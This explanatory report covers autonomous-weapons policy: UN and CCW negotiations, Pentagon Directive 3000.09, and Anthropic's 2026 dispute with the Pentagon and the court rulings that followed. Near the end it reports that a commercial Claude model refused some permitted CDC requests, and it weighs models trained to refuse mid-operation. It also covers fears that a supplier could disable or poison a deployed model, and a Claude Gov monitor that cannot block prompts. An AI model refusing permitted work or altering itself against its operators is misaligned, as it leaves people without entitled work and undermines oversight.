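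A much larger majority has supported action in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It adopted the next, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolution, joined Russia in voting against it. Both countries also opposed two broader resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

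The 76 states that explicitly favour negotiations are a better measure of support for a treaty than the 164 votes in favour. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for further discussion while opposing a ban.

### Do the consensus rules prevent progress?

Varella (2024) titled an editorial on the talks "The Minority Wins Again" (*CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*). The objection is that any member can block a text, so the states most likely to use autonomous weapons can decide how strict the rules on them will be. The deletions of September 2026 fit this description, and so does the November decision, because more than half the members already favoured negotiations.

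States can still reach agreement by consensus. The ban on blinding lasers was agreed this way under the same convention, though it may have been easier to reach because few armies depended on the weapon. In 2026 the group agreed on a characterization of autonomous weapons after years of failure. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention, so they are at least discussing the same text. For this reason, South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.

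Supporters of a treaty have other options. Panama suggested considering Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can ask for a conference on a new protocol. Such a conference would probably work by consensus too, so individual states might still be able to block a protocol. Willing states could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

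The mine ban treaty led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and several European countries near Russia have recently left, citing the military threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could contain the ICRC's proposed bans and firm limits on how long and over what area the weapons may operate. It would bind only the states that joined, which at first would probably not include those whose armies use such weapons most.

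## How do American rules and AI companies' terms limit autonomous weapons?

American rules allow autonomous weapons without requiring a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. An AI company can set a stricter limit by refusing to supply its models for such weapons. When Anthropic did so in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on the label.

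### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. Someone must determine that the planned use is careful and complies with the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, but nobody has to steer the weapon or approve its individual targets.

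Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must stay within the time and area its users intended, and be robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

A test in open desert would therefore not be enough if the enemy could move its vehicles into a town. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so if testers find that a munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, officials still have to decide whether that rate is low enough for the roads where the army wants to use it.

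Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A working group advises the officials and includes the department's lawyers, its chief AI officer and its director of operational testing.

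The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, though not from testing. The table applies the exemptions to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Exempt | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against drones | Exempt | The 2023 version extends the exemption to uncrewed craft |
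| Drone that can strike only targets its pilot selected | Exempt | Semi-autonomous, provided it cannot pick new targets if the link fails |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Exempt | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of one model | Required | Selects its own targets and is not defending anything |
| Supervised gun that selects people | Required | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |

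The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress requires the department to tell the defence committees about any waiver, but the department does not need legislators' consent. It must also tell the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

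Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviews are. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals the reviewers have rejected.

### The overdue revision

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the memorandum also tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster, make sure fielded systems are robust and controllable, and keep commanders accountable. In late September the press reported that the revised directive had not appeared, and there were still no reports of its publication by early December. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force.

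Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. Even a small change could let some weapons avoid senior review, for example if the new text treated a swarm hunting for a scattered tank formation as semi-autonomous.

The department can rewrite the directive by itself. Senators have proposed rules on human judgment and incident reporting. If these became law, a later defence secretary could not remove them without Congress.

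The Pentagon is reorganising to field more drones. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that it is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo with a plan to choose the command's first commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

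Despite its name, the command's stated mission is to build unmanned systems, many of which pilots steer remotely. The announced plan does not change the directive's review. But a command meant to build drones quickly and in large numbers may have more weapons to put through review and more reason to ask for waivers.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails, memos and public statements from Anthropic and the Defense Department to reconstruct their dispute over limits on military use. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not at first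 treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in place, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

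Anthropic's main reason for its proposed limits on weapons use was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. In January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's military expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping limits it considered essential would contradict its values.

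The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, or if the department's own tests showed that Claude was good enough, but the argument from values could still hold. The refusal left a great deal of military work open to Claude, including ranking targets for people to approve, because decision-support software is not an autonomous weapon.

### The government's answer

On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

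Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that today's technology cannot perform some uses safely and reliably.

Michael set out the government's objections in a four-page memo on 2 March. According to the memo, Anthropic had insisted on terms that would constrain the department more than the law does and had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, and its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Michael warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war.

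Some of these objections look weaker in the court record. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The questioning during operations was a remark by an unnamed executive to another supplier, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

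### The ban and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude inside the Maven system to rank targets. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

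Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that these were separate legal authorities.

In California, Judge Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that it did not apply to Anthropic. The department had first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do so, the department argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

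On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The courts also disagreed about the cause of the designation. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the label followed from the contract terms Anthropic refused, not from its speech.

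Both sides have argued from the unpredictability of AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited similar limits as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. If unpredictability justifies removing Claude from military systems, it also justifies caution about the models that replace it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of the company. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and dissented.

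For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

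Several commentators think the majority went too far. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade body, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Anthropic cases are about procurement and free speech, so they will not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

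### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved.

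The restriction on weapons adds little to the existing rules, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. However, OpenAI said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a looser directive would not automatically loosen the contract. In an internal memo written during the dispute and later leaked, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

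In April 2026, Google reached a classified agreement that, according to press reports, allows the use of its models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The word "appropriate" is as flexible here as in the directive.

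Suppose the Pentagon wanted a language model to direct munitions that search 20 square kilometres for tanks, and the senior reviewers had approved the system. Anthropic's terms would forbid this even though it was lawful. OpenAI's would forbid it only if a law or policy required human control in that case, and Google's only if the human oversight was not "appropriate". Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, whether the use was allowed would therefore depend heavily on the department's own policy and how the department interpreted it. According to the White House, the department had agreements by May with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

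### Should a supplier set limits on weapons?

Opponents of letting AI companies restrict military use of their products argue that it weakens accountability, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier set its own limits, a commander using software from five companies would have to follow five sets of rules.

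The proposed call for an exception best illustrates the problem. An officer with hostile drones approaching could not wait while a supplier's executives discussed whether to grant one. The company might also change its mind between operations.

The argument for supplier limits is that makers usually know a lot about where their products fail. Aircraft manufacturers state the speeds and loads their aircraft can bear, and air forces do not regard these limits as a veto. Matthias's point about operating manuals also applies. A company that sold a model for a task it expected the model to fail at would share the blame for any resulting deaths. Customers can also check claims about reliability, and the Pentagon must already test its weapons.

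The government's reply that the law sets the limits is weaker for autonomous weapons than for most other weapons. The law of armed conflict does not specify how long a weapon may search for a target or whether a person must approve the target, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive. Terms that allow "any lawful use" therefore leave many of the difficult choices to the customer.

On balance, a company should be free to rule out uses of its model before it signs a contract, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere. Giving a company the right to approve exceptions during an operation is much harder to defend. One company's refusal also may not protect civilians, because a competitor could supply a model for the same weapon that is equally unreliable or worse.

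### What a contract can secure after delivery

Anthropic could not technically enforce its limit on autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company's role in deploying Claude on military systems ends when it provides the model. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the deployed model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer had connected Claude to a launcher, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else, and the work would probably have been classified.

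A company could try to enforce the limit by training the model to refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. But a model that receives only coordinates and vehicle types may be unable to determine whether a person will check its answer before an attack. A refusal during an operation is also close to what the D.C. Circuit's majority feared. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on.

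A supplier that runs the model on its own or a partner's servers has more control over it than one that hands over a copy. A drone that lost its radio link would also lose access to a model in the cloud. However, running the model on a server would not stop people from letting it choose the targets and send their coordinates to simple munitions before the link failed.

Contracts also do not cover weapons that do not use the supplier's model. The Harpy seeks out and attacks radars without a language model, and a munition can recognise vehicles with a small network that the army owns. An army could also use a model whose parameters anyone can download.

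Even a contract that requires a person to approve every target may secure very little control, because an army could comply by hurrying the reviews. A stronger contract would set a minimum time for review and require the army to record every approval, test reviewers by planting known errors among the proposed targets, and let an inspector with the right clearance read the results. The Pentagon could put the same requirements into its revised directive, where they would apply to every weapon the directive covers, whoever supplied the software.
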